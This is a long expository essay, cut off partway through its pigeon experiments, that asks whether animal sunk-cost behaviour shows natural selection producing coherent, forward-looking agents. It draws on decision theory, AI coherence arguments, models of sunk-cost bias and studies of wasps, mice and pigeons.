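# Animal sunk-cost behavior as evidence on whether strong selection produces coherent, forward-looking agents

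## The question and the ideas it rests on

A sunk cost is time, effort, food or money already spent that no later choice can recover. The usual advice is to ignore sunk costs because, as *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* explains, every future open to the chooser includes the same sunk cost, so it cannot make one future better than another. People often let sunk costs influence their choices anyway, and researchers have looked for the same behavior in other animals. Their findings bear on the wider question of whether a strong optimization process, in this case natural selection, produces agents that choose consistently and consider only future outcomes.

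A mouse waiting for a food pellet can give up at any moment and look for food elsewhere. If it has 10 seconds left to wait, its prospects are the same whether it has already waited 5 seconds or 15, and it can't recover that time by staying or leaving. Yet experimenters have reported that mice, rats and people all become more reluctant to give up the longer they have waited. A forager that stays because of the time it has lost loses more time it could have spent eating, which over a lifetime ought to reduce its number of offspring. Why would an evolved forager let the time it has already waited affect its decision?

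Sunk-cost sensitivity means that an animal is more likely to continue because it has already spent more, with everything that bears on the future held equal. Most of the difficulty in testing for it is in holding those things equal. A mouse that has waited 15 seconds for food may be hungrier than one that has waited 5, or may have learned something about the food from the wait, and in either case the two mice don't face the same future.

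The puzzle interests people outside biology because some writers on artificial intelligence argue that strong optimization of any kind pushes agents to pursue goals consistently. Natural selection has been optimizing animals for a very long time, so their behavior is evidence on this claim.

### Utility, coherence and the past

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome: if a mouse prefers chocolate pellets to plain ones, chocolate gets the higher number. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability:

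EU(act) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. If each berry is worth one point, a bush with an even chance of six berries or none has an expected utility of three, and beats a bush with a sure two. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends the formula on the ground that a good decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have, and give the likelier ones proportionally more weight.

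Utility need not be proportional to the amount of food. Zentall, in *What Suboptimal Choice Tells Us About the Control of Behavior*, describes an animal whose steady food source yields too little to keep it alive through the night. A riskier source that occasionally yields more may be its only chance of survival, so the animal is better off gambling even if it gets less food on average.

An agent is coherent if it chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of one consistent utility function, whether or not it actually calculates anything. Glimcher (2022) gives a standard example of incoherence, a chooser who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. This chooser will pay a cent to swap a pear for an orange, another to swap the orange for an apple, and a third to get the original pear back. No utility function over fruit fits those trades. Thoma points out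 that expected utility theory excludes certain combinations of preferences but doesn't prescribe what an agent's ends should be. A mouse that always prefers plain pellets to chocolate is therefore no less coherent than one that always prefers chocolate.

What the utility function may depend on matters a good deal for sunk costs. An outcome utility depends only on the states of the world a choice leads to, such as how much food a mouse ends up with and how soon. A history utility depends on the whole sequence of events, so the past can change the value of the same future. Someone who values keeping promises has a history utility, because handing over ten dollars is worth more to them if they promised it yesterday.

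Suppose, for illustration, that the pellet is worth 12 points and each remaining second of waiting subtracts 1, so staying for the last 10 seconds is worth 2. Leaving is worth 3 because there is other food nearby. A mouse with this outcome utility leaves on both occasions. If the other food were poorer and leaving were worth only 1, the mouse would stay on both. Its choice is the same on both occasions because the time it has already waited, 5 seconds or 15, isn't part of the calculation.

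Now suppose the mouse also loses a tenth of a point for every second of waiting that it abandons. Leaving is then worth 2.5 after 5 seconds and 1.5 after 15, while staying is worth 2 in both cases. The mouse leaves after the short wait and stays after the long one, yet it maximizes a single fixed function. So sunk-cost sensitivity conflicts with an outcome utility over food and time, but it does not by itself show that an animal is incoherent. This defense may be weak, though, because any behavior maximizes some history utility.

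### Natural selection as an optimizer

*The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, lists variation, heritability and differences in survival and reproduction as the three requirements for selection. Suppose mice in one population differ in how long they wait before giving up, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this. If the mice that give up sooner raise more young, giving up sooner becomes more common. Over many generations, this process resembles a search for the most successful behavior.

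Success here has a technical meaning. In *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins define an optimal strategy as one that maximizes fitness. They compare actions by their effect on reproductive value, which is roughly what an animal in a given condition can expect to contribute to later generations. This common currency lets a biologist weigh a mouthful of food against a risk of being eaten, much as an economist compares apples and oranges by their utility.

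But mice inherit a decision rule, or the means of learning one, rather than a list of correct choices. A rule spreads or dies out according to its average results over all the situations in which animals use it. Imagine a habitat where any wait that has already lasted 10 seconds is usually about to end. A mouse with the rule "after 10 seconds, stay" might choose well in 95 long waits out of 100 and badly in the other five. Those five mistakes harm the mouse, but they will not eliminate the rule unless some mice carry a variant that does better overall. If a variant requires more memory or attention, its better choices must also make up for that added burden.

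A well-adapted animal can do badly in a laboratory. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) argue in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved (the native environment), but some of them may perform very badly in a new one. An observer who sees only the bad performance cannot tell whether selection produced a poor rule or one that works well in the native environment.

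Selection is also a limited optimizer. Bhui and colleagues note that a useful variant may never arise, that one gene may affect several traits at once, and that the environment may shift before a population has adapted to it. Populations climb steadily toward a peak of fitness only under restrictive conditions. And where a mistake barely reduces fitness, there is almost no pressure to remove it. Any argument from animals to optimizers in general has to allow for this, because a flaw may have survived because the pressure against it was weak.

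### Three meanings of "rational"

In 2006 Alex Kacelnik, a behavioral ecologist at Oxford, distinguished three senses of rationality that writers on animal choice had tended to conflate. Philosophers and psychologists ask whether the reasoning behind a decision was sound (PP-rationality). Economists ask only whether choices are consistent with one another, whatever produced them (E-rationality). Biologists ask whether behavior maximizes fitness, including the benefit to an animal's kin (B-rationality). Bhui and colleagues use Kacelnik's labels.

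An animal can meet one of these standards and fail another. Animals commonly choose consistently without reasoning, and Bhui and colleagues cite numerous studies of nonhuman animals that found this. They add that consistency may even be easier for a simple mind. An animal could also, in principle, be consistent without being fit. If it reliably preferred the less nourishing of any two foods, it would starve even though its choices met the economist's standard of consistency.

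*Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) discusses a real example from a chapter by Kacelnik, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio. It concerns the constant-ratio rule, a strict consistency requirement. If a bird picks A over B two times out of three, the rule requires it to keep picking A twice as often as B when C is also on offer. Female ruffs, which are wading birds, are worse off when they follow the rule.

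In a contrasting case from the same chapter, some animals occasionally choose a food source they know is poorer, which lets them check whether it has improved. Their choices can look intransitive, like the fruit trader's, but the habit serves them well because food sources change. Berg and Gigerenzer conclude from the two cases that economic consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behavior.

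That conclusion is odd because Berg and Gigerenzer also report that Kacelnik and colleagues define biological rationality as *consistent* fitness maximization, which makes every biologically rational animal consistent by definition. The two claims are compatible only if we specify carefully what the animal is choosing between. The sampling animal's choices are inconsistent if the options are just poor food and good food, but they may be consistent if choosing the poor food also provides information about the poor source and choosing the good food provides none.

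Berg and Gigerenzer warn that with enough freedom to redescribe the options, the consistency requirement excludes very little. Someone who picks an apple over an orange on Monday and the orange on Tuesday is inconsistent if the options are just fruit, but consistent if "an apple on Monday" and "an apple on Tuesday" count as different goods. They would rather drop the requirement and study how well an animal's actual decision process suits its surroundings, while Kacelnik and colleagues want to keep it. For the waiting mouse, the dispute is over whether "ten more seconds, having waited 5" and "ten more seconds, having waited 15" are the same option, and what would justify calling them different.

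### Two readings of the same behavior

On one reading, animals are evidence that strong selection need not yield coherent agents. Researchers have found violations of the rules of rational choice in starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and even amoebas. These findings conflict with an expectation that Huneman and Martens (2017) set out, that evolved organisms should be rational choosers because selection and rational choice are both maximizing processes. That expectation may have been wrong from the start. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* states that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence." Selection works through reproductive results, so an inconsistent rule persists if its results are good enough. Sunk-cost sensitivity would then be another example, and a telling one, because animals forage every day and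 their survival depends on it.

The rival reading is that the behavior looks incoherent only because the observer left out part of the animal's state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences aren't inconsistent, because her appetite changed between the choices. A test of consistency therefore has to keep the chooser's state the same. This is harder with animals than with people. An experimenter can describe the options to a person in words, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, often by eating, and this training may itself change the animal's state.

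Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this on European starlings. The birds learned about two good food sources, one with bigger portions and one with shorter delays, matched so that the ratio of food to delay was equal. They also learned about a "decoy", a source with half that ratio. A consistent chooser's preference between the good sources should not depend on which decoy is present. But the decoys supplied different amounts of food over a session, and starlings with the decoy that supplied less chose the bigger portions more often. When the researchers evened out the birds' intake with extra food, they no longer detected a difference. Varying how much the birds ate also produced the shift with no decoy present.

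The decoy groups had only six starlings each, and the shift in the group without extra food fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The result without decoys was much firmer (p < 0.01). Together, the results are good evidence that hunger, rather than a quirk in how the birds compared options, changed these preferences, but they don't show that hunger explains inconsistent choices in general. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004), a summary published the same day, notes that Schuck-Paim and colleagues expressly denied that state explains every reported inconsistency in animal choice.

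Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues bring the argument closer to sunk costs in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. Standard theories of rational choice make optimal behavior path independent, meaning that it depends on the current state and not on how that state came about. If "state" covers only the animal's surroundings, any influence of the past looks like a mistake. But when conditions change gradually, past conditions help predict future ones. An animal that has just been through a food shortage has some reason to expect more of the same, and its low energy reserves reflect that shortage. If the present state also includes the animal's reserves and expectations, the past can affect its choices without violating path independence.

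Fawcett and colleagues also allow for a position between the two readings. An experimenter may remove the link between past and future, and an animal whose rule suits its more predictable native environment will still respond as if the link existed. Its choices in the laboratory are then mistakes, even though the rule works well in the wild. Fawcett and colleagues warn against accepting an adaptive explanation just because it is plausible, since one such explanation does not exclude others. A model should predict where a bias will be strong and where it will be weak. They suggest that some biases should be stronger in animals that eat clumped, short-lived foods such as fruit and nectar than in grazers, whose food is stable and widespread.

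An appeal to the animal's state therefore needs evidence. Anyone who explains the waiting mouse's choice this way has to identify what differs inside the animal between 5 seconds and 15, and then show that changing it changes the choice. Otherwise "state" just means whatever would make the behavior coherent. Anyone who calls the behavior incoherent must also show that the two futures were equal for the animal, not just by the experimenter's clock.

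Kacelnik told Scientific American, in *Why It's So Hard to Junk Bad Decisions*, that a systematically bad choice in a single species could be an accident of history. But if a very different species makes it too, he said, "there must be some reason why evolution doesn't eliminate this form of behavior." He was commenting on the work with mice, rats and people. Watzek and Brosnan (2020) have since extended the evidence to two kinds of monkey in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*.

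Shelly Flagel, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved in the work, cautioned that parallels between rodent and human behavior always come with caveats. Scientific American noted one such caveat, that the rodents were waiting for food and the people for entertaining videos, which are related but different activities. All these species are also mammals and may have inherited the habit from a common ancestor, which would explain its origin but not why it lasted. Kacelnik's "some reason" could be that the underlying rule is beneficial overall in the wild, or merely that the mistake does too little harm for selection to remove it.

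## Why optimization pressure is said to produce coherence, and what would count against it

Kacelnik expected evolution to eliminate a systematically bad choice unless something prevented it. Some writers on AI expect the same of any strong optimizer. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. An agent with incoherent preferences will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy. This is a plan that does no better than some available alternative in any case and worse in at least one, by the agent's own preferences.
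2. A dominated strategy wastes something the agent values, such as money, food or time, and brings nothing in return.
3. A strong optimization process removes waste wherever a better alternative is easy to find.
4. So a strongly optimized agent will have few incoherent preferences left, or at least few that cost it anything.

Step 1 seems to go back to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, defends the first two steps in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) and the third in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the reference website Arbital.

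### How incoherence wastes money, fruit and time

The usual illustration of step 1 is a money pump, a series of trades, like the fruit trader's, that each look good to the agent but together leave it poorer. The Arbital article describes a traveler who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. She will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city she likes better than the one she is in. If she starts in Berkeley, three rides bring her back there $150 poorer. Four such loops would use up $600 that she could have kept by staying in Berkeley. Her preferences among cities are circular, but she consistently prefers more money to less, so she ends up worse off by her own standards.

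Animals don't use money, but Yudkowsky points out that the taxi fare can equally stand for time wasted going in circles. An agent can also lose out without going in circles. In another of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. This happened because she valued an orange at four apples when buying and only two or three when selling.

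The waiting mouse can lose points in a similar way. Suppose again that staying for the last 10 seconds is worth 2 points and leaving is worth 3. The mouse faces this choice twice, once after waiting 5 seconds and once after waiting 15. If it leaves the first time and stays the second, it gets 5 points. If it leaves both times, it gets 6. A bias toward staying does harm only when it makes the mouse stay when leaving is worth more. If leaving were worth only 1 point, staying would be the better choice anyway, and the bias would do no harm.

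Sunk-cost sensitivity can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Before the wait begins, the mouse's best plan is to leave at 15 seconds, but when the time comes it stays. Yudkowsky describes a comparable reversal in people, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, even though the second choice is the same as being offered the first pair only if a coin lands heads.

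Suppose you flip a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails gives you whichever option a switch is set to, currently the $1 million option. Before the flip, you pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. The coin lands tails, you now prefer the certain million, and you pay another penny to move the switch back. You have spent two cents to leave the switch where it was. If the coin had landed heads, you would have lost one cent, so leaving the switch alone would have been better in both cases.

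Someone might reply that they value the feeling of certainty, and a mouse might likewise just dislike abandoning a wait. Yudkowsky grants that valuing a feeling isn't a mathematical error. He objects that the person gives up a real chance at a larger prize for a minute's comfort, which is rarely what they care about most. That is a judgment about what matters to people, and there's no obvious way to make a similar judgment for a mouse.

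Step 3 doesn't require anyone to recognize the waste as irrational. The traveler may notice only that she is short of money. A learning program may get less reward when it wastes resources, and an animal may leave fewer offspring. The Arbital article explicitly includes this last case as a "fitness criterion", so its argument covers natural selection.

The article also allows for exceptions. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, an optimizer might overlook a particular kind of incoherence, and some incoherence may be harmless. But Yudkowsky expects that if a human could predict a violation in an advanced agent, and the violation was large enough to be worth noticing, it would also do enough damage to be worth removing. This depends partly on the agent being able to work out whatever a human observer can. A mouse can't do that, so a predictable flaw in mice is evidence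 about what selection leaves in place, but much weaker evidence about what a highly intelligent agent would leave in itself.

### A force toward coherence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argues that losses from incoherence create an incentive that makes coherent agents more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Rohin Shah had objected that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Grace replies that coherence also depends on an agent's preferences and beliefs, and compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way, but only the second has a reason to change.

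Grace describes three ways the incentive could act. An agent might reform itself, the process that produces agents might favor coherent ones, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. She mainly discusses the first and expects the other two to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through. The other two matter most for animals.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a rough list of conditions that must hold before an agent will correct itself. Each condition changes when selection, rather than the agent, makes the correction.

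| For an agent to correct itself | For selection to correct the flaw |
|---|---|
| The agent can detect the flaw. | Nobody has to detect it. Animals with the flaw must leave fewer offspring. |
| The likely loss is large enough for the agent to give it priority. | The loss must be large and frequent enough to lower average reproduction. |
| The prospect of loss motivates the agent to change. | No motive is necessary, but the loss must be a loss of fitness. |
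| The agent is able to alter its preferences. | A heritable variant without the flaw must arise, and must not cost more than it saves. |

Selection therefore doesn't require an animal to be aware of its mistake or motivated to correct it. A mouse that never notices a mistake can still have descendants that avoid it. The size of the loss and the availability of a better variant still matter, and probably matter more, because selection can act only on losses that animals actually suffer. An agent that understands why money pumps work, by contrast, could fix a weakness before anyone exploits it.

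The third row of the table also implies that selection removes losses of fitness, which need not be losses by the animal's own preferences. A mouse with a history utility that penalizes abandoned waits is coherent, but selection would still act against it because it eats less than a mouse without the penalty and on average raises fewer young. AI Impacts makes a similar point about an AI system's creators, who want the system's preferences to match their own and may have no separate interest in its coherence.

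The argument predicts more than coherence in animals. Offspring depend on food, time and safety, whatever the animal feels about its past, so selection should favor animals that choose as if they had an outcome utility over those things. Behavior that leaves an animal with fewer offspring would therefore count against the prediction, even if a history utility could make that behavior coherent.

*Agency and Coherence* argues that the pressure toward coherence grows once a population contains coherent agents, because they have an incentive to exploit incoherent ones. Without such agents, situations arise at random, so an incoherent animal suffers only when it happens to meet one where its incoherence does harm. A forager waiting at a bush, with no trader offering it carefully chosen swaps, may never face the sequence of choices that would harm it most, although an experimenter can easily arrange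 one.

Grace concedes that the force toward coherence has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and gives the Allais paradox as an example. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further, asserting that no animal, including humans, has strong coherence and suggesting that such coherence may be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. Grace is more cautious because engineers have built computers that quickly learned to do things evolution took far longer to produce, so a slow result under evolution may not carry over to other processes. She adds that evolution may also have favored apparent incoherence, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. Her caution seems right, particularly for a bias whose harm in the wild nobody has measured.

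### How much a sunk-cost bias can cost

How large that loss is depends on more than the strength of the bias. Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, analyze a seller who has T days to sell something, such as a car. The seller gets one offer a day and pays c for each day of waiting, in parking fees for example. On the last day, the seller must accept that day's offer.

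By day t the seller's sunk cost is c(t − 1). The bias makes selling today feel worse by λc(t − 1), where λ is the strength of the bias (zero for an unbiased seller). With λ = 1 and c = $1, a seller who has waited five days feels that selling now would cost an extra $5.

Kawase and Nakayoshi compare three sellers who differ only in what they expect of their own bias. The optimistic seller is biased today but expects to be free of the bias tomorrow. The naive seller expects the bias to stay at today's level. The sophisticated seller correctly expects it to grow as the costs mount. The table gives each seller's worst possible shortfall in expected profit compared with an unbiased seller, then the results of an example with 12 days, c = 1, λ = 1 and offers spread evenly between 0 and 8.

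| Seller | Worst-case loss | Worst case for T = 12, c = λ = 1 | Expected profit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | λc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2 | 55 | 3.120 |
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 5.000 |
| Sophisticated | λc(T − 1) | 11 | 4.757 |

The naive seller loses nothing because the same penalty applies to selling now and to selling later. The penalty cancels when the seller compares the two, so the seller makes the same choices as an unbiased one.

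The optimistic seller applies the penalty only to selling today, so waiting looks too attractive. On day t this seller may turn down an offer that is up to λc(t − 1) better than waiting. With λ = c = 1, this limit is 0 on the first day, 1 on the second and so on up to 10 on the eleventh, which add up to the 55 in the table. In the example, the lowest acceptable offer rises from about 4 on day 1 to almost 9 on day 6. No offer exceeds 8, so from then on the seller rejects every offer until the last day, then accepts that day's offer.

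The sophisticated seller makes the opposite mistake and sells too soon. This seller foresees that every day of waiting will add to the bias, and so acts as if waiting cost (1 + λ)c a day. The lowest offer this seller will accept at the start is about 2.3, compared with about 4 for an unbiased seller.

Of the three sellers, only the optimistic one becomes more reluctant to quit as the costs mount, which is the pattern experimenters have reported in mice. If the mice resemble any of these sellers, they resemble the one that can lose the most. But the worst case of 55 requires a particularly unlucky series of prices. The optimistic seller lost only about 1.9 in the example, and the worst case falls to 1 when there are three days to sell. A bias of this kind might do little harm to an animal whose waits are short.

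The loss doesn't always grow with the cost of waiting, either. With no deadline and offers between 0 and 8, an optimistic seller with λ = 1 who pays 1 a day has about a 20% chance of never selling. At 4 a day, the same seller takes the first offer and loses nothing, because waiting is no longer tempting. A habitat where waiting is more harmful could therefore select less strongly against the bias.

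The bias can do much more damage in other tasks. Kawase and Nakayoshi cite a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which each step toward a fixed reward has a cost, and the costs can differ. The optimistic agent's shortfall can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the sophisticated agent's is never more than λ/(1 + λ) of the reward, or half of it when λ = 1. None of these are models of foraging, but they show that the same bias can be harmless or ruinous depending on the task and on whether the agent foresees its own bias. Selection might reduce the damage without removing the bias, for instance by making animals choosier about which waits they start.

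### When remembering the past prevents a loss

In these models, an unbiased agent doesn't need to consider what it has already invested. But some agents need to remember earlier choices to avoid a loss, which is a problem for step 1 of the argument.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the step lacks the mathematical support its defenders claim. The best known of the theorems they usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives four conditions under which an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function, but it doesn't involve dominated strategies. Yudkowsky points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. That theorem does concern dominated strategies, but Thornley notes that it assumes two of the four conditions. Yudkowsky describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem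 ought to exist, not as proofs.

One assumption of Wald's theorem is that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might prefer neither. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If the extra dollar makes no difference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can then represent your preferences, so you are incoherent by the standard of expected utility.

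Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg alone A−, and the album B. You prefer A to A−, but you can't rank B against either of them. Your preferences permit you to swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves you a dollar poorer. John Wentworth and David Lorell conclude in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

Thornley replies that your preferences don't require you to make both swaps. You could follow a policy of never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. If you had given up A for the album, you would refuse A− and keep the album. If you had owned the album all along and never turned down A, you could accept A−. The offer is the same in both cases, an egg for an album, but whether you can accept it under the policy depends on how you got the album.

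This can look like sunk-cost sensitivity, because the person who gave something up for the album holds on to it more firmly than the person who got it free. An experimenter could tell the two apart by offering A itself in exchange for the album. The policy allows that trade, because it only rules out options worse than A, but a person who clung to the album because of what they gave up for it should be reluctant to accept.

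Sami Petersen gives a more general proof in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, an agent looks ahead at its available plans, rules out any that are clearly worse by its own preferences, and chooses among the rest. It must also avoid any plan that was worse than another plan available to it earlier. An agent that follows this rule and reasons backward from the possible endings never chooses a dominated plan, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. Even without looking ahead, an agent whose preferences contain no loops like the traveler's can't be forced into a sure loss by a series of known trades, although its choices may still lead to one.

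One worry about the rule is that, over many choices, the agent might come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen responds with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five meters away. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But its persistence doesn't reveal a preference for hay, because the mule could just as well have set off toward the water.

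Some economists and psychologists think that people's attachment to past choices works much like this. Michael Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, argues that people who can't rank their options put their goals at risk if they choose arbitrarily, and that sticking to the status quo is the most obvious protection. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, extend a similar account to the sunk-cost effect. They distinguish how a person evaluates options from the policy the person follows when that evaluation is incomplete. Someone with no clear preference can then continue with an earlier choice as a cautious policy, without misjudging what the options are worth.

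This plausibly explains some human persistence, but not all of it. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), an article about this research, gives the example of the novelist John le Carré, whose first two books sold modestly before his third became an international bestseller. His editor was right to keep buying his work, but a good forecast of the third book would have justified that decision without considering the money already spent.

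Incomplete preferences are also a doubtful defense of the waiting mouse. A pellet in 10 seconds and other food nearby differ mainly in amount and delay, which a forager constantly has to trade off. A gap in preferences is more believable when the options differ in kind, such as food and safety. Even then, an animal can avoid loss by its own preferences and still lose fitness. If the hay would do more for the mule's survival than the water, a mule that picks the water loses fitness, even though it doesn't prefer the hay.

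Thornley and Petersen do show, though, that a choice can depend on the past without being wasteful. Such dependence in animals therefore can't by itself count against the claim that selection produces coherence. An observer also has to know what the past changes for the animal and what the animal loses by choosing as it does.

### What would count against the argument

An observation of sunk-cost sensitivity counts against the argument, as applied to natural selection, only if it passes five tests. If it fails one, it leaves open an explanation that the argument's defenders can accept, but the failure doesn't make it evidence for coherence.

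1. **Equal prospects.** The animals that have spent more and those that have spent less must face the same future rewards, delays and risks, and have the same alternatives.

2. **Equal information.** The spending must not have taught the animal anything about the future, as a long wait does in a habitat where long waits usually end soon.

3. **Equal internal state.** Hunger, fatigue and the values the animal has learned to attach to its options must be the same. Memory is harder to deal with, because an animal that has spent more may remember doing so. If the bare memory of a cost counted as a relevant difference, no observation could ever pass. A memory should count only if it bears on what the animal stands to gain or lose, as the memory of turning down A does.

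4. **No statistical artifact.** The main danger is attrition bias, a false pattern that arises because the cases still present late in a process differ from those that dropped out early. If some mice are patient and others aren't, the ones still waiting at 15 seconds will mostly be the patient ones. The group will seem to grow more persistent even if no mouse changes.

5. **A cost in the native environment.** The behavior must reduce fitness where the decision rule evolved, compared with a variant that selection could realistically have produced. A loss in the laboratory isn't enough. Researchers also need to estimate the cost separately from the fact that the behavior has survived. Otherwise a defender of the argument could dismiss any bias at all by saying that it must have been too cheap for selection to remove.

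## Whether past investment drives persistence in wasps, nesting parents, pigeons and monkeys

Biologists were arguing about sunk costs in animals long before experiments timed how long mice would wait for food. In 1972 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that whichever parent had invested less in the young so far would be more tempted to desert and leave the other to raise them, because it had less to lose. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle replied in 1976 that this reasoning was a fallacy, because the parent's choice should depend on how much more care the young need and how likely they are to survive.

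Dawkins and Carlisle could also explain why parents might seem to be influenced by past investment. Older young have already had more care, but they also need less from now on. Suppose two broods have four chicks each, and one needs 5 more days of feeding while the other needs 15. A parent that could keep only one brood should keep the first, even if it had forgotten its past work. So when parents defend older broods more fiercely, an observer can't tell whether they are responding to past care or to the care still needed.

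Biologists call the mistake the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding even though they knew it would lose money.

Past investment and future prospects don't always rise together, so field researchers can compare their effects. *Intensity of Nest Defense of White-Winged Choughs* (2025) describes an Australian bird whose nest defense almost doubled between the building stage and incubation, when there were eggs to lose. Defense showed no statistically reliable increase after that, although the adults' total investment kept growing. The study's likely explanation for the later stages is that defense has less future benefit, because chough chicks grow too large for most nest predators. The evidence is modest, though, because a real increase could have been too small to detect.

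### Wasps and mouse mothers

The best-known field case is the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, which Dawkins and Jane Brockmann described in 1980. A female stocks a burrow with paralyzed katydids (relatives of crickets) as food for her larvae. Occasionally two females stock the same burrow and then fight over it. The fight lasts until one wasp flees and the other keeps all the katydids, according to a passage from Dawkins's book *The Extended Phenotype* quoted by FEE, an American economics education foundation.

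Dawkins and Brockmann found that when two wasps fought over a burrow, each fought for a time proportional to the number of katydids she had brought herself. If one had brought three and the other two, both were fighting over the same five, so the case comes close to passing the first of the five tests, equal prospects. It may fail the second, equal information, because a wasp may have no way to count the katydids in a burrow. Her own catch would then be her best guide to the total, since the burrow should hold at least that many.

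Dawkins and Brockmann took seriously the possibility that a rule based on the wasp's own catch is the best one available to an insect with her senses, even though it ignores the rival's contribution. Selection could replace the rule only if some wasps could assess the whole store without too much effort.

Dario Maestripieri and Enrico Alleva ran a much cleaner experiment on mouse mothers in 1991. They measured how aggressively each mother defended her litter against a male intruder on the eighth day after birth. There were four groups:

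| Pups during the first eight days | Pups when the intruder arrived |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 4, because the researchers removed four a few hours earlier |
| 8 | 8, because the researchers removed four but returned them after ten minutes |

The last group controlled for any effect of the disturbance itself on the mothers' behavior. Mothers in the first and third groups had the same number of pups to lose but had done very different amounts of past work, and they were about equally aggressive. Mothers with eight pups at the time of the test defended them more vigorously than mothers with four.

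This design equalizes prospects about as well as an experiment on parents can, although pups from a litter of eight may be smaller than pups from a litter of four. The researchers found no sign of sunk-cost sensitivity. They chose each litter's size, so this result can't be due to devoted mothers happening to raise more young.

Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed the animal evidence in 1999 and concluded that no case was an unambiguous example of the sunk-cost fallacy. Whenever animals seemed to honor past investment, they could instead have been responding to what they stood to gain or lose in the future. Arkes and Ayton thought adult humans commit the fallacy because they apply the rule "don't waste" too widely, while animals and young children don't use such abstract rules.

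Paula Magalhães and Geoffrey White challenged that verdict in a 2016 review. By then, laboratory experiments had found animals persisting at a disadvantage, and larger investments appeared to increase their persistence, as they do in people. If so, a rule that only human adults learn can't be the whole explanation. Arkes and Ayton were probably right about the field cases they examined, but whether the challenge succeeds depends on the laboratory experiments.

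Later field claims still have trouble separating the effect of past investment from other causes of persistence. *Food-washing monkeys recognize the law of diminishing returns* (2025) reports that some wild monkeys carried sandy cucumber slices to the sea, sometimes walking upright because their hands were full, and then washed them longer than the estimated optimum of about 2.4 seconds a slice. The paper attributes the extra washing in some monkeys to the effort of the walk. But the same monkeys strongly disliked sand, which could also explain the extra washing. A better test would compare monkeys that had carried equally sandy food different distances.

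### Pigeons that don't know the odds

Researchers can set the future costs in a laboratory. But none of the laboratory experiments with pigeons, monkeys or mice described here measured how much persistence reduces fitness in the wild, so the other four tests still apply to them, but they can't pass the fifth, which requires a cost in the animal's native environment.

In *The Role of Discriminative Stimuli in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Navarro and Fantino (2007) describe their 2005 experiment on four pigeons. A pigeon pecked a key until food arrived. This took 10 pecks on half of the trials, 40 on a quarter, 80 on an eighth and 160 on another eighth. At any time the bird could peck a second key once to cancel the trial and start a new one with the same odds.

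A bird that always persists needs, on average,

½ × 10 + ¼ × 40 + ⅛ × 80 + ⅛ × 160 = 45 pecks for each portion of food.

A bird that escapes after 10 unrewarded pecks succeeds on half of its trials. It needs two trials on average, with one escape peck between them, so each portion takes an average of 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 pecks. A bird that persists needs more than twice as many.

In the condition where the food key changed color after 10, 40 and 80 unrewarded pecks, all four birds escaped from every long trial in the five sessions for which data survive. In the other condition, where the key stayed white, one bird still escaped almost every time, but the other three finished between 97% and 100% of the long trials.

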